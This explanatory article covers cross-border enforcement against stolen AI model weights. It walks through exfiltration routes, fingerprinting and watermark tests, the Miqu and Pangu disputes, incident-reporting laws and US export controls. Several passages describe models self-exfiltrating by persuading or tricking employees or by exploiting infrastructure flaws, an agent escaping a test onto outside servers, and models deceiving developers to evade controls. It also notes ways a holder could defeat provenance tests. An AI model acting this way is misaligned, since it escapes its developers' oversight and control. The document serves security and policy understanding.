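# Cross-border enforcement against stolen or exfiltrated model weights

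## What is taken when model weights are stolen, and what getting them back could mean

Cross-border enforcement against stolen model weights means acting, by law or by technical means, against someone abroad who holds a copy of an AI model without its developer's permission. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in files that can cross a border in hours, while a state's power to search premises or seize computers, which lawyers call enforcement jurisdiction, normally ends at that border. The hard cases arise in permissive jurisdictions, countries that cannot or will not act against someone holding the weights on their territory.

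### A file that runs without its maker

A model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers that software adjusts repeatedly during training until the model predicts its data well. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may have about a trillion of them. At 8 bits each, they take up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte, which fits easily on a portable drive. Sending them over a line of 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. A thief who first rounds each number to 4 bits halves the file size and the transfer time, but makes the model somewhat worse. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the full transfer takes more than nine days, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing but doesn't stop a patient thief from copying the whole file.

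*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes weights as the end product of a developer's whole investment in a model and warns that an adversary who steals them could wipe out years of technological advantage.

To run the copy, its holder needs a description of how the weights fit together, a program that does the arithmetic, and chips with enough memory. The description is tiny compared with the weights and is often stored with them. Suitable programs are free to download, though they may need some adapting for an unusual design. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, just enough to load the model. An ordinary weights file has no mechanism for contacting the developer or requiring its approval.

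Most of the developer's controls don't come with stolen weights, because account bans, filters and monitoring run on the developer's own servers. Refusals trained into the model do come with the weights, but a holder can train them out, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary could do so and redistribute the unconstrained version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the danger to that of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and adds that a stolen model might come with none of the precautions that a deliberate release allows. The holder of a stolen model also has no reputation or business to protect by behaving well.

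### How a copy gets out

Exfiltration means copying data out of a system without permission. An outsider has to break in first, but an insider already has a password and knows where things are, and so, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out, can skip the elaborate intrusion. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an insider may be working for somebody outside. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) identifies foreign governments and criminal organisations as possible partners.

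In a leak, unlike a theft, the developer or someone it trusted lets the data out through carelessness or indiscretion. Meta gave thousands of researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody passed them on. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish called this predictable in AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024). In March 2026, a packaging error exposed some 500,000 lines of source code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). That code did not include the model itself, so nobody can run Claude from it.

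In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to machines its developer does not control. Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote the standard account of the idea, *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023). He names three routes: the model persuades an employee to take the weights out, tricks an employee into doing so, or exploits security flaws in the infrastructure it runs on. To an investigator, the first two would look much like insider theft.

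Distillation means training another model on a model's answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused China-based AI companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale, using millions of requests. CyberScoop reports that the companies spread these requests across different accounts and platforms. Distillation is a different problem from weight theft because the weights never leave the developer's servers, so there is no stolen copy to recover.

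### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That finding provides little information about leaks, which include the cases of LLaMA and NovelAI, an image generator owned by Anlatan. A November 2022 copyright complaint to Google lists Anlatan as the sender and objects to the unlawful distribution of leaked checkpoint files, which are saved sets of weights. A Hugging Face discussion thread, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes the complaint, although one commenter there doubts that Anlatan ever complained to the host of the model under discussion.

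The nearest thing to a confirmed theft since then happened at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026 intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. On 24 October an intruder got in again, through an outside cloud provider, and ran unauthorised work on Fireworks' development machines. The company's first notice reported no sign of access to customers' models, but its update of 9 November said the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Two Chinese-language reports, 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) and 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), say the incomplete models were unfinished model weights.

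The accounts disagree on which intrusion was responsible. Claims Journal says the models were taken in the early October breach. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists only account details, billing data and secrets (credentials that let people and programs log in) for that breach, and says the datasets and "other AI-related data" were taken in the second. Either way, the December 2025 finding now needs qualifying, but only slightly, because half-trained weights belonging to a hosting firm's customers are far from a finished frontier model. Fireworks also links the breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it, so the intruders may not have been after the weights. None of these reports mentions the files appearing online or for sale.

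No one has publicly shown that any weights were exfiltrated in the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped. In one of these incidents, OpenAI's models got out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-hosting site. The LessWrong post *But have the weights left the server* argued that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that no weights left.

The thin record of thefts is more reassuring about some kinds of theft than others. If someone had posted a leading developer's closed model on the open internet, thousands of people would have downloaded it and the theft would be widely known. An intelligence service that stole one would keep quiet, and the developer might never notice or might prefer not to disclose it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and notes that some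 developers have made no public commitment on securing their weights.

### Recovery and containment

When someone copies a developer's model weights, the developer still has them and can keep serving its customers, but it loses exclusivity and the power to decide who uses the model and for what. Recovering a stolen painting returns it to the owner and takes it from the thief, because there is only one painting. Seizing a disk of stolen weights and returning it to the developer removes only that copy. It restores neither exclusivity nor control, because the holder may have made other copies.

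Recovering stolen weights is therefore better defined as ending every unauthorised holder's ability to use them than as getting them returned. Holders can lose that ability by returning the weights, deleting them or losing the key to an encrypted file. The definition is deliberately strict, so if four of five holders delete their copies, the developer still has not recovered the weights.

Containment is a more modest aim, which is to limit where, how widely and at what scale the remaining copies can run. A holder is partly contained if they can keep only one server running, or if every reputable hosting company turns them away. Punishment is a separate aim. Imprisoning the thief may deter others, but it does not remove the existing copies.

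Legal ownership is of limited help once model weights are stolen. Leike counts a model as under your control if you can take it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it, and his rule of thumb is to ask whether it is running on your servers. Once it runs on somebody else's, he writes, you will usually lack that control even if you legally own the model. The developer can write to whoever administers the machines, but they may not answer. A court judgment confirming the developer's title would strengthen that request but would not by itself restore control.

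### Can anyone undo an exfiltration?

Leike thinks probably not. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Copying the weights is cheap.
2. Nobody can find and secure every copy.
3. One surviving copy is enough.

It follows from these three premises that exfiltration is irreversible. Leike states the first two and qualifies the conclusion with "likely". He doesn't state the third, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

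The first premise is hard to dispute for a file that fits on a portable drive. The second takes a little time to become true. If police stop an insider at the airport with the only stolen copy, nothing irreversible has happened yet, and a developer that interrupts a nine-day transfer on day four may have lost only a useless fragment. Once a full copy reaches a machine abroad, the position worsens quickly. Even a cooperative host country could search every site it knew about and still not prove that no other copy existed. Some holders want few copies, such as a spy agency protecting its secrets or a broker who can charge more for a model that nobody else is selling, but they have equally good reason to keep a backup.

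The third premise, that one copy is enough, fails in two circumstances. One is when the thief copied the weights in encrypted form and the key never left the developer's control. Then even a thousand copies are not enough. If the developer destroys its copies of the key, it makes every stolen copy useless without having to find any of them, and this counts as recovery in the full sense. But a model has to be decrypted somewhere to run, and a thief who takes the weights from that point, or who also takes the key, gets a working file.

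The other circumstance is a shortage of chips. One eight-chip server can serve a modest number of users or run a few agents. It cannot serve a country or run tens of thousands of agents in parallel on research or hacking, which is where much of the strategic value of a frontier model lies. A holder with so few chips can do only a fraction of what the developer does with the weights. The shortage contains the theft but does not amount to recovery, since the holder can wait, save up for more chips, or smuggle them. How many chips the holder needs also depends on the harm, and a single server might be enough for help with a biological weapon.

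Leike expects an escaped model to become outdated because it would struggle to compete with the laboratories at building better ones. A stolen model should also become outdated if the thief lacks a first-rate research staff. Delaying a rival's use of a stolen model at scale by two years could therefore have great commercial value, even if the weights are never recovered. Delay is less useful against dangers that don't depend on having a leading model. A model that can find vulnerabilities in a water utility's software can still find them after better models exist, unless someone has already used a better model to fix them.

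Nobody can undo the exfiltration of unencrypted weights once copies have spread beyond reach, but others can still influence how much a holder can do with them.

### One theft in four versions

How far that influence goes depends on who has the copy. The differences are easier to see in a single test case where a one-terabyte model goes from a US developer's servers to a permissive jurisdiction, and the holder there varies. The model is unencrypted unless stated otherwise.

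In the first version, a state's intelligence service keeps the weights on a few guarded machines and tells no one. There may be few copies, but that hardly helps recovery, because the state holding the weights is also the authority that would have to search for them. A state is also the most likely holder to have large numbers of chips.

In the second version, a criminal broker has the model and wants to sell it. Each sale adds another holder. But the broker needs buyers, payment and somewhere to host a sample, and may want to travel abroad, so authorities have more chances to stop someone involved.

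In the third case, the weights are posted publicly for anyone to download for free. The second premise then holds fully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the risks of open-weight models spread "internationally and irreversibly" once the weights are out, and a download works the same way whether or not the developer consented to the posting. Most people who get a copy will have had no part in the theft, and many will live in countries that are willing to enforce the law.

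In the fourth case, the model moved itself. Perhaps no person decided on the theft, and the machines the model runs on may belong to a hosting company that doesn't know its customer is a model. Leike imagines such a model paying its own cloud bills through some kind of work, quite possibly criminal. Like any other holder of the weights, it needs chips whenever it runs, but there may be nobody to arrest.

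## Detecting a theft and proving whose weights they are

Before anyone can act against the holder in any of these four versions, somebody has to show that the model running abroad is the stolen one. That means asking whether anything left the developer's servers, whether the suspect model descends from the developer's, and who took it. Answering one of these questions may help little with the others. A developer may have logs showing that a terabyte went out overnight but not know where it ended up, or it may find its model on a foreign website and have nothing in its logs to explain how it got there.

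### Was anything taken?

Most evidence of a theft is in the developer's own records, such as logs of who opened the weight files and how much data each machine sent to which address. These records are better evidence of access than of copying, because encrypted outgoing traffic looks much the same whether it contains weights or a routine backup. An unusually large transfer can still suggest copying, for example when a machine that normally sends short text answers sends a terabyte. But an intruder with administrator's rights can edit the logs, so a careful developer keeps a second set where the intruder can't reach it.

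Even an honest victim can take weeks to work out what happened, as Fireworks AI did. In a less obvious theft, the first clue might be a suspiciously good model appearing abroad. The developer would then have to prove that the model's weights are its own before it could establish that a theft had occurred.

### With the file in hand

A stolen model is easiest to identify when someone posts the file unaltered. The developer computes a hash, a short code that depends on every bit of a file, for both copies. If the hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes. But changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and people who hold a copy usually alter it. They fine-tune the model (train it further on new material), prune it (cut parts out), merge it with another model or round its numbers to save memory. Proof then depends on a fingerprint, a measurable feature of a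 model's weights or behaviour that identifies where it came from and survives these changes.

Models have fingerprints because training starts from random numbers. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and shuffling them along with their connections wouldn't change the output. Their order depends on the random start. In a copy, unit 17 still does roughly what it did in the original, even after a lot more training.

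*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models share an origin. It pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, then measures how well their positions agree. If the models began from separate random numbers, every ordering is equally likely, so the researchers can calculate an exact p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong arising by chance. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same design, all 69 related pairs had tiny p-values, many below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of a computer's standard number format. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of what its ancestor Llama 2 had originally received. The test found no relation between two models that the researchers trained on the same data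 by the same recipe but from different random starts.

A thief can easily defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a second test, which uses two sets of weights in each layer that must be shuffled in the same way for the model to keep working. The test matches each set separately and checks that the two matchings agree. Unlike the first test, it doesn't guarantee an exact p-value, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. It still found the link after the researchers replaced any one of a model's 32 feed-forward blocks, which contain much of the model's weights, with a version trained from scratch.

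Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the models' embedding tables, which hold one row of *n* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Their method finds the rotation that best lines up one table with the other. For related models this comes out close to a plain reordering of the columns, and for unrelated ones it is a random rotation. The closeness to a reordering gives a score *c*, which can be at most *n*, and the p-value is then roughly bounded by

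ln *p* ≤ ln(*n*!) − *c*²/2.

The first term is a penalty for picking the best of *n*! possible reorderings.

In one experiment, they threw away the embedding table of a small Qwen model with *n* = 896 and retrained the model with a different vocabulary on 12 billion tokens. The penalty, ln(*n*!), is about 5,200 for this model. After 1.6 billion tokens the score was 94.5, which made *c*²/2 about 4,470. That was less than the penalty, so the test found nothing. By the end the score was 325.9, *c*²/2 was about 53,100, and the p-value was around 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰. A thief who changed the vocabulary and retrained only briefly would therefore have got past this step, but investigators could still compare the rest of the weights.

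Zhang and Goldstein's method made no errors on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for such tests, where four older methods were between 81% and 99.6% accurate. Adding random noise to a copy didn't hide it, since noise as large as the embedding weights left the method's score above 99% of its maximum. That much noise also reduced two models to near guesswork on a multiple-choice exam. A more skilled thief could apply an arbitrary rotation to the whole model, which doesn't change its answers, and a negative result on the embeddings would then prove little.

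Other fingerprints come from a model's internal states as it runs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models by giving both the same 200 prompts and recording how strongly each layer changes the signal passing through it. The method made no errors on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. This is a very good result, but zero false alarms in 672 independent trials would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 0.5%, and these trials were not independent because all the models came from seven families.

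The same paper found that older tools often mistake unrelated models for related ones. At the cutoff it used, a well-known fingerprint called REEF flagged all 672 unrelated pairs as related, and two similar methods flagged 98% and 71% of them. An expert witness who relied on one of these methods at that cutoff could have wrongly linked most unrelated models to the stolen weights. Part of the problem was the similarity measure, which with 200 samples could give two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976 out of 1. Correcting for that helped only partly, because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways.

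Definitions of a related model also differ. Tang and colleagues count distilled models as related, while Zhu and colleagues treat a model distilled only from another's answers as independent. Zhu and colleagues' definition is the right one for weight theft, because distillation takes no weights. A developer who relies on a looser test may prove distillation instead of theft.

### When the holder only answers questions

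A spy agency will not hand over the weights for inspection, and a broker may offer buyers only a chat window. Investigators then have to work from the model's answers, which vary with the prompt, the settings and chance. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a large gap in reliability between tests of this kind and tests with access to the weights. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some fingerprints turn up in unrelated models and others disappear when somebody modifies the original.

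*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether two models are related by checking whether they make the same unusual mistakes. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model firmly and consistently gets wrong and that unrelated models rarely get wrong in the same way. The check takes 38 seconds. With the cutoff set so that 1% of unrelated pairs were wrongly flagged, the test identified 87.8% of related pairs, while four earlier methods identified between 7% and 19%. Much of that gap came from differences in prompt format. When both models in a pair received plain prompts, Stemma identified 90% of related pairs and the best competing method identified 82%.

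Query tests are much better at confirming an existing suspicion than at finding a stolen model among many, even with a false-alarm rate of only 1%. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 models on the internet and one of them is the stolen model. The test will raise about ten false alarms and will probably catch the real one, so any given hit has only about an 8% chance of being right. If other evidence had already put the chance that a particular model was stolen at 50%, the same hit would raise it to about 99%.

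Zhang and colleagues did not test their method against a holder who tries to evade detection. They say a holder could do this by changing how the model behaves on the public question set from which the probes come. They also warn against relying on the score alone for attribution or enforcement.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, based on the order of the model's training data, which only the developer is likely to have. Models memorize text seen later in training slightly better than text seen earlier. The developer therefore measures the probability the suspect model assigns to thousands of training passages and checks whether later passages tend to get higher probabilities. Because the order was random, an unrelated model can show this trend only by chance, and the p-value is again exact. It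 was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. Three of the models that best evaded the test had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries, about 100,000 tokens for one family of models and 5 million for others. A holder might well notice somebody feeding in long stretches of odd text. Kuditipudi and colleagues have a version that needs no queries, only text the model has produced, which is what an investigator would have if a state used a stolen model to write propaganda. The developer retrains several copies of its model on a reshuffled final stretch of data and tests whether the text fits the original better than it fits the copies. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials came out above 0.06.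 In experiments on toy models, the method lost its power after fine-tuning on about 1% as much data as the original training used. It would probably fail to detect a state agency that customises its stolen model a little and publishes only short texts.

### Marks put there on purpose

A developer plants a watermark deliberately, unlike a fingerprint, for example by training the model to answer a secret nonsense phrase with a particular code word. If a suspect model produces the code word, nobody has to argue about statistics. But the developer has to plant the mark before the theft, and Kuditipudi and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks. Revealing the phrase in open court also lets every other holder of the weights learn what to remove. Watermarks in a model's text output are a different technique. They are little use here because the usual kind works through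 the program that picks each word, and a thief runs their own program.

Unlike natural fingerprints, watermarks can differ between copies of the same model. A developer that gives weights to ten partners can plant a different mark in each copy and trace a leaked file to the partner it came from, though not to a particular person.

### Miqu and Pangu

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people noticed that its answers closely resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on X. He blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer, and said the file was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. He did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer.

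Zhu and colleagues later compared miqu with Llama 2-70B and got a p-value too small to represent, against 0.571 and 0.539 for two unrelated models of the same size. This confirms one part of Mensch's account, that miqu descends from Llama 2. It doesn't connect miqu to Mistral, since anybody could have fine-tuned Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. To make that connection by fingerprint, Mistral would have had to compare the leaked file with its own private one. Mensch's admission settled the matter in public, but such admissions are easy to get only when the victim doesn't much mind the leak.

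No admission settled the Pangu dispute. In July 2025 Yoon, Chun and colleagues, writing as the "Honest AGI Community", claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B (expanding it into a larger model and training it further). For each layer, they measured how widely the attention weights, which control which words the model relates to each other, spread around their average. They then checked whether that spread rose and fell through the layers in the same way in both models. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927. Most other pairs were between 0.3 and 0.7, though pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

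Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied this, saying that it had not made the model by further training another company's model, that the architecture included its own innovations, and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

The accusation is stronger than it first looked in one respect, because the same method caught 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate when Zhang and Goldstein ran it on LeaFBench. But LeaFBench has no upcycled models, and the accusers allege upcycling. The accusers did check one documented case of upcycling, another Qwen model, and the patterns stayed similar. A correlation between two smooth curves of a few dozen points is also much weaker evidence than a match between thousands of individual units, because many curves have similar shapes by chance.

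The paper would also be hard to defend under cross-examination. It gives Pangu's claimed training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another, credits a well-known fingerprinting method to the wrong authors, and goes straight from similar weights to accusations of fabrication and misconduct. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu among models "of unclear origin". It looks more likely than not that Pangu was derived from Qwen2.5-14B, but this is well short of proven. Huawei has published Pangu's weights, so a neutral expert could run the stronger tests without its permission. Even a conclusive result would not show a theft, because Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that permits reuse with attribution.

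### What a court or a foreign ministry would accept

Courts have no special standard for model weights. In a US civil case, the claimant usually has to show that its account is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A federal judge deciding whether to admit an expert's method considers whether it has been tested, how often it errs, whether other specialists have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. The weight-based tests do well on the first two points. Stemma, with its known error rate and the warning in its paper, would be useful as supporting evidence.

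A p-value of 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰ rules out coincidence, but it is not the probability that the defendant is innocent. Somebody may have mixed up two files, which happens far more often than a chance match that improbable. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that one popular research model had been trained on a different dataset from the one in its documentation, apparently through a simple mistake. A defence lawyer would therefore focus less on the mathematics than on where the suspect file came from, who handled it and whether the developer's reference copy is the model the developer claims it is.

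If two models match, either could be derived from the other, or both from a third. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't reconstruct family trees. The developer therefore needs dated evidence that its model came first, such as training logs, intermediate versions of the weights, and hashes deposited with a third party before the dispute. In a trade-secret suit, it would also have to show, among other things, that it took reasonable care to keep the weights secret.

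A developer will probably be reluctant to prove its case abroad if that means sending a terabyte of secret weights to a court in a country it doesn't trust, but it may not need to send them. Tang and colleagues' fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, and Zhang and Goldstein's method compares one pair of matrices at a time. A neutral expert could run either test and disclose only the result.

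Foreign ministries have no rules of evidence and can act on intelligence that they would never show to a court, but they need a case that persuades other governments. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that accusations of wrongful cyber acts against states should be substantiated, but did not say how. A direct match of weights that allied laboratories can reproduce would be about the strongest technical evidence possible. A host state could easily dismiss a query test run by the victim alone as a commercial smear.

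### Who took it

None of these tests can identify the thief. A perfect match shows that the holder has the developer's model, but the holder may have bought it from a broker or downloaded it from a public site. To identify the thief, investigators need login records, payment records, seized devices or a witness, and much of this evidence is in countries that may not cooperate. Attributing the theft to a state requires further proof, because under international law a private hacker's act generally counts as the state's own only if the hacker acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

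Charging a named culprit can take years. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures less than four weeks after it came to light, but US prosecutors did not announce charges against a named individual until September 2018, nearly four years later. After a delay that long, a stolen model would probably be outdated. Measures that depend only on showing that a model is stolen, such as asking a host to take it down, can work much sooner than those that require a culprit.

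If the model moved itself, the developer's records of its actions may show that it did, provided the model didn't tamper with them. Otherwise, investigators may correctly arrest an employee who carried the weights out but never learn that the model persuaded the employee to do it.

### Who has to be told, and how fast

Others can help only if they know about the theft, but the developer may prefer to keep it quiet. Three sets of rules limit the developer's freedom to do so, and they apply under different conditions.

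California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Exfiltration of a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The law puts the same kind of condition on loss of control, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) highlight as one of the incidents it covers. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model but never used it, the theft would therefore not be reportable under the exfiltration provision. A model that escaped by itself might be reportable even if no one were injured, because a separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that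 materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act was originally broader than California's SB 53. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered theft, unauthorised access or "escape of the model weights" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and it set a 72-hour reporting deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments that brought much of the text closer to California's but kept the deadline. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, improves on SB 53 more through faster reporting than through broader scope.

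The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is the most direct of the three. Companies that voluntarily sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code expressly includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", even if nobody was hurt. It also lists loss of control as a systemic risk. Stix and colleagues point out that the Code's definition, unlike several others, doesn't necessarily require the loss to be irreversible, so a company could not easily argue that an escape fell outside the definition because staff had shut the copy down.

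None of the three requires a developer to warn the government of the country where the copy has ended up. A US company that has signed the Code must report to the EU, and the AI Office may involve national authorities there. A government elsewhere depends on the developer choosing to warn it or on the US government passing the message along. This can take months. Australia did not hear until September 2026 about a breach that an OpenAI agent had committed in June.

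## Export controls on model weights

A developer that has proved a foreign file is its own model must still show that the holder broke a law. US export law is an obvious candidate because it is written to apply to an item anywhere in the world, even after it changes hands. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. For 22 months the regulations explicitly listed the weights of the most advanced AI models, although nobody ever had to comply with that entry.

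### What counts as an export

An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, or if it is of US origin, wherever it is now. Some foreign-made items are subject too, because they contain enough controlled American content or were produced with American technology or equipment. An item that is subject to the EAR may or may not need a licence, depending on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

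An "export" is sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, which includes copying a weights file to a foreign server or carrying it abroad on a drive. Sending the item from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and passing it to a new user within the same foreign country is an "in-country transfer".

"Release" means revealing technology or source code to a foreign person, by letting them inspect it or by passing it on in speech or writing. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export" and counts as an export to the person's home country. An engineer on a work visa who opens a weights file in a California office may therefore have received an export.

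The regulations also require a licence from someone who uses a stolen password or key to release technology to themselves, to the same extent as if someone else had sent it to them. A hacker therefore can't argue that nobody exported anything. Moving a file with strong end-to-end encryption across a border is generally not an export, provided nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo, and the licence requirement applies instead to handing over the key.

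### Why license something a thief will take anyway?

A licensing rule works on people who apply for licences. A company that wants to keep its model in a Gulf data centre asks BIS, and either accepts the conditions or drops the plan. A spy who steals weights is already committing several crimes and won't apply for a licence. The added charge of exporting without one, even with a maximum sentence of 20 years, is unlikely to deter him if he never expects to be tried in the United States.

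The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns that after even one diversion of model weights, it would be difficult to prevent further spread. The rule aimed to keep the best models out of poorly guarded places where they could be stolen. That is sensible, but it does nothing about a copy taken from the developer's own servers in the United States, as in the test case.

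After a theft, export law is more useful against third parties than against the thief. A hosting company, buyer or payment firm in a third country may have American customers, suppliers or bank accounts to lose. If the original export was unlawful, these firms break US law by knowingly dealing in the weights. An export charge is also simpler than trade-secret theft in one respect, because prosecutors need not show that the developer took reasonable care to keep the weights secret. Both advantages depend on the export having required a licence.

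### ECCN 4E091

The EAR's control list gives each kind of item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The 2025 rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The operation count included fine-tuning but not data collection and curation.

Sending such weights to any other country required a licence. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 favoured destinations, including Britain, Germany and Japan, and normally refuse the rest. Companies based in the favoured destinations did not need a licence if they met certain security conditions. They could also keep the weights in other countries, except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, which include China. BIS also exempted the foreign staff of American and allied companies from the deemed-export requirement.

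A foreign-direct-product rule extended the control to models trained abroad. Such rules make a foreign product subject to the EAR because American technology or equipment helped to make it. BIS treated advanced chips as part of the "plant" that had produced the weights, so a model trained overseas on controlled Nvidia chips fell under US law. The model remained controlled after fine-tuning or compression on any chips, even if a thief had changed its hash by rounding its numbers to 4 bits.

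BIS chose training compute as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. The proxy soon became outdated. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold would have missed all of these models, including some that had advanced the frontier.

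It could easily have missed the model in the test case too. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per token for each parameter in use:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens.

A trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters on every token reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a small part of the network for each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token doesn't reach the threshold until about 330 trillion tokens, twenty times as many. The stolen file is one terabyte in both cases, and the two models may be about equally useful to a thief.

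Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that officials had been told not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about renting out computing power, formally rescinded the 2025 rule and took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that 4E091 was among the provisions removed. The entry therefore remained in law until that date, although commentators often date its end to the May 2025 announcement, and some to President Trump's return to office. The foreign-direct-product rule for weights covered only items in that entry, so it no longer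 applies to anything.

### What still applies to unlisted weights

Weights remained subject to the regulations after the entry was removed. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that a US-origin item that is not on the control list is still subject to rules about who receives it and what they use it for. Most unlisted items can go to most countries without a licence, but they need one for embargoed destinations such as North Korea, for companies on the Entity List, and for uses such as building nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

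Another of these rules requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows it is going to a military-intelligence user in one of a set of countries that includes China and Russia. A thief who steals a model for such a user knows this. The first version of the test case, in which a state holds the weights, may therefore still involve an unlawful export. But the rule covers only the intelligence arms of the armed forces, so a civilian spy agency may fall outside it.

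If the broker operates in a country under no embargo, is not on a restricted-party list and has no prohibited use in mind, sending him the stolen weights probably required no export licence, though the theft is still a crime. He may violate export controls later by reselling the model to somebody who could not lawfully have received it.

BIS can also create a licence requirement for a particular company by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for stopping sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters are private and take effect immediately, without public consultation. They work well when a few known companies control the supply, as with advanced chips. They are less suited to stolen weights, because BIS can't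 send a letter to a thief it can't locate, and a letter to the developer doesn't bind a third party who has never seen it.

### General Prohibition Ten

The tenth of the EAR's ten general prohibitions has the most reach after a theft. It forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, store, use or service an item subject to the regulations while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a buyer can't avoid liability by deliberately not asking. People can break this rule even if they had no part in the original export or have never been to the United States.

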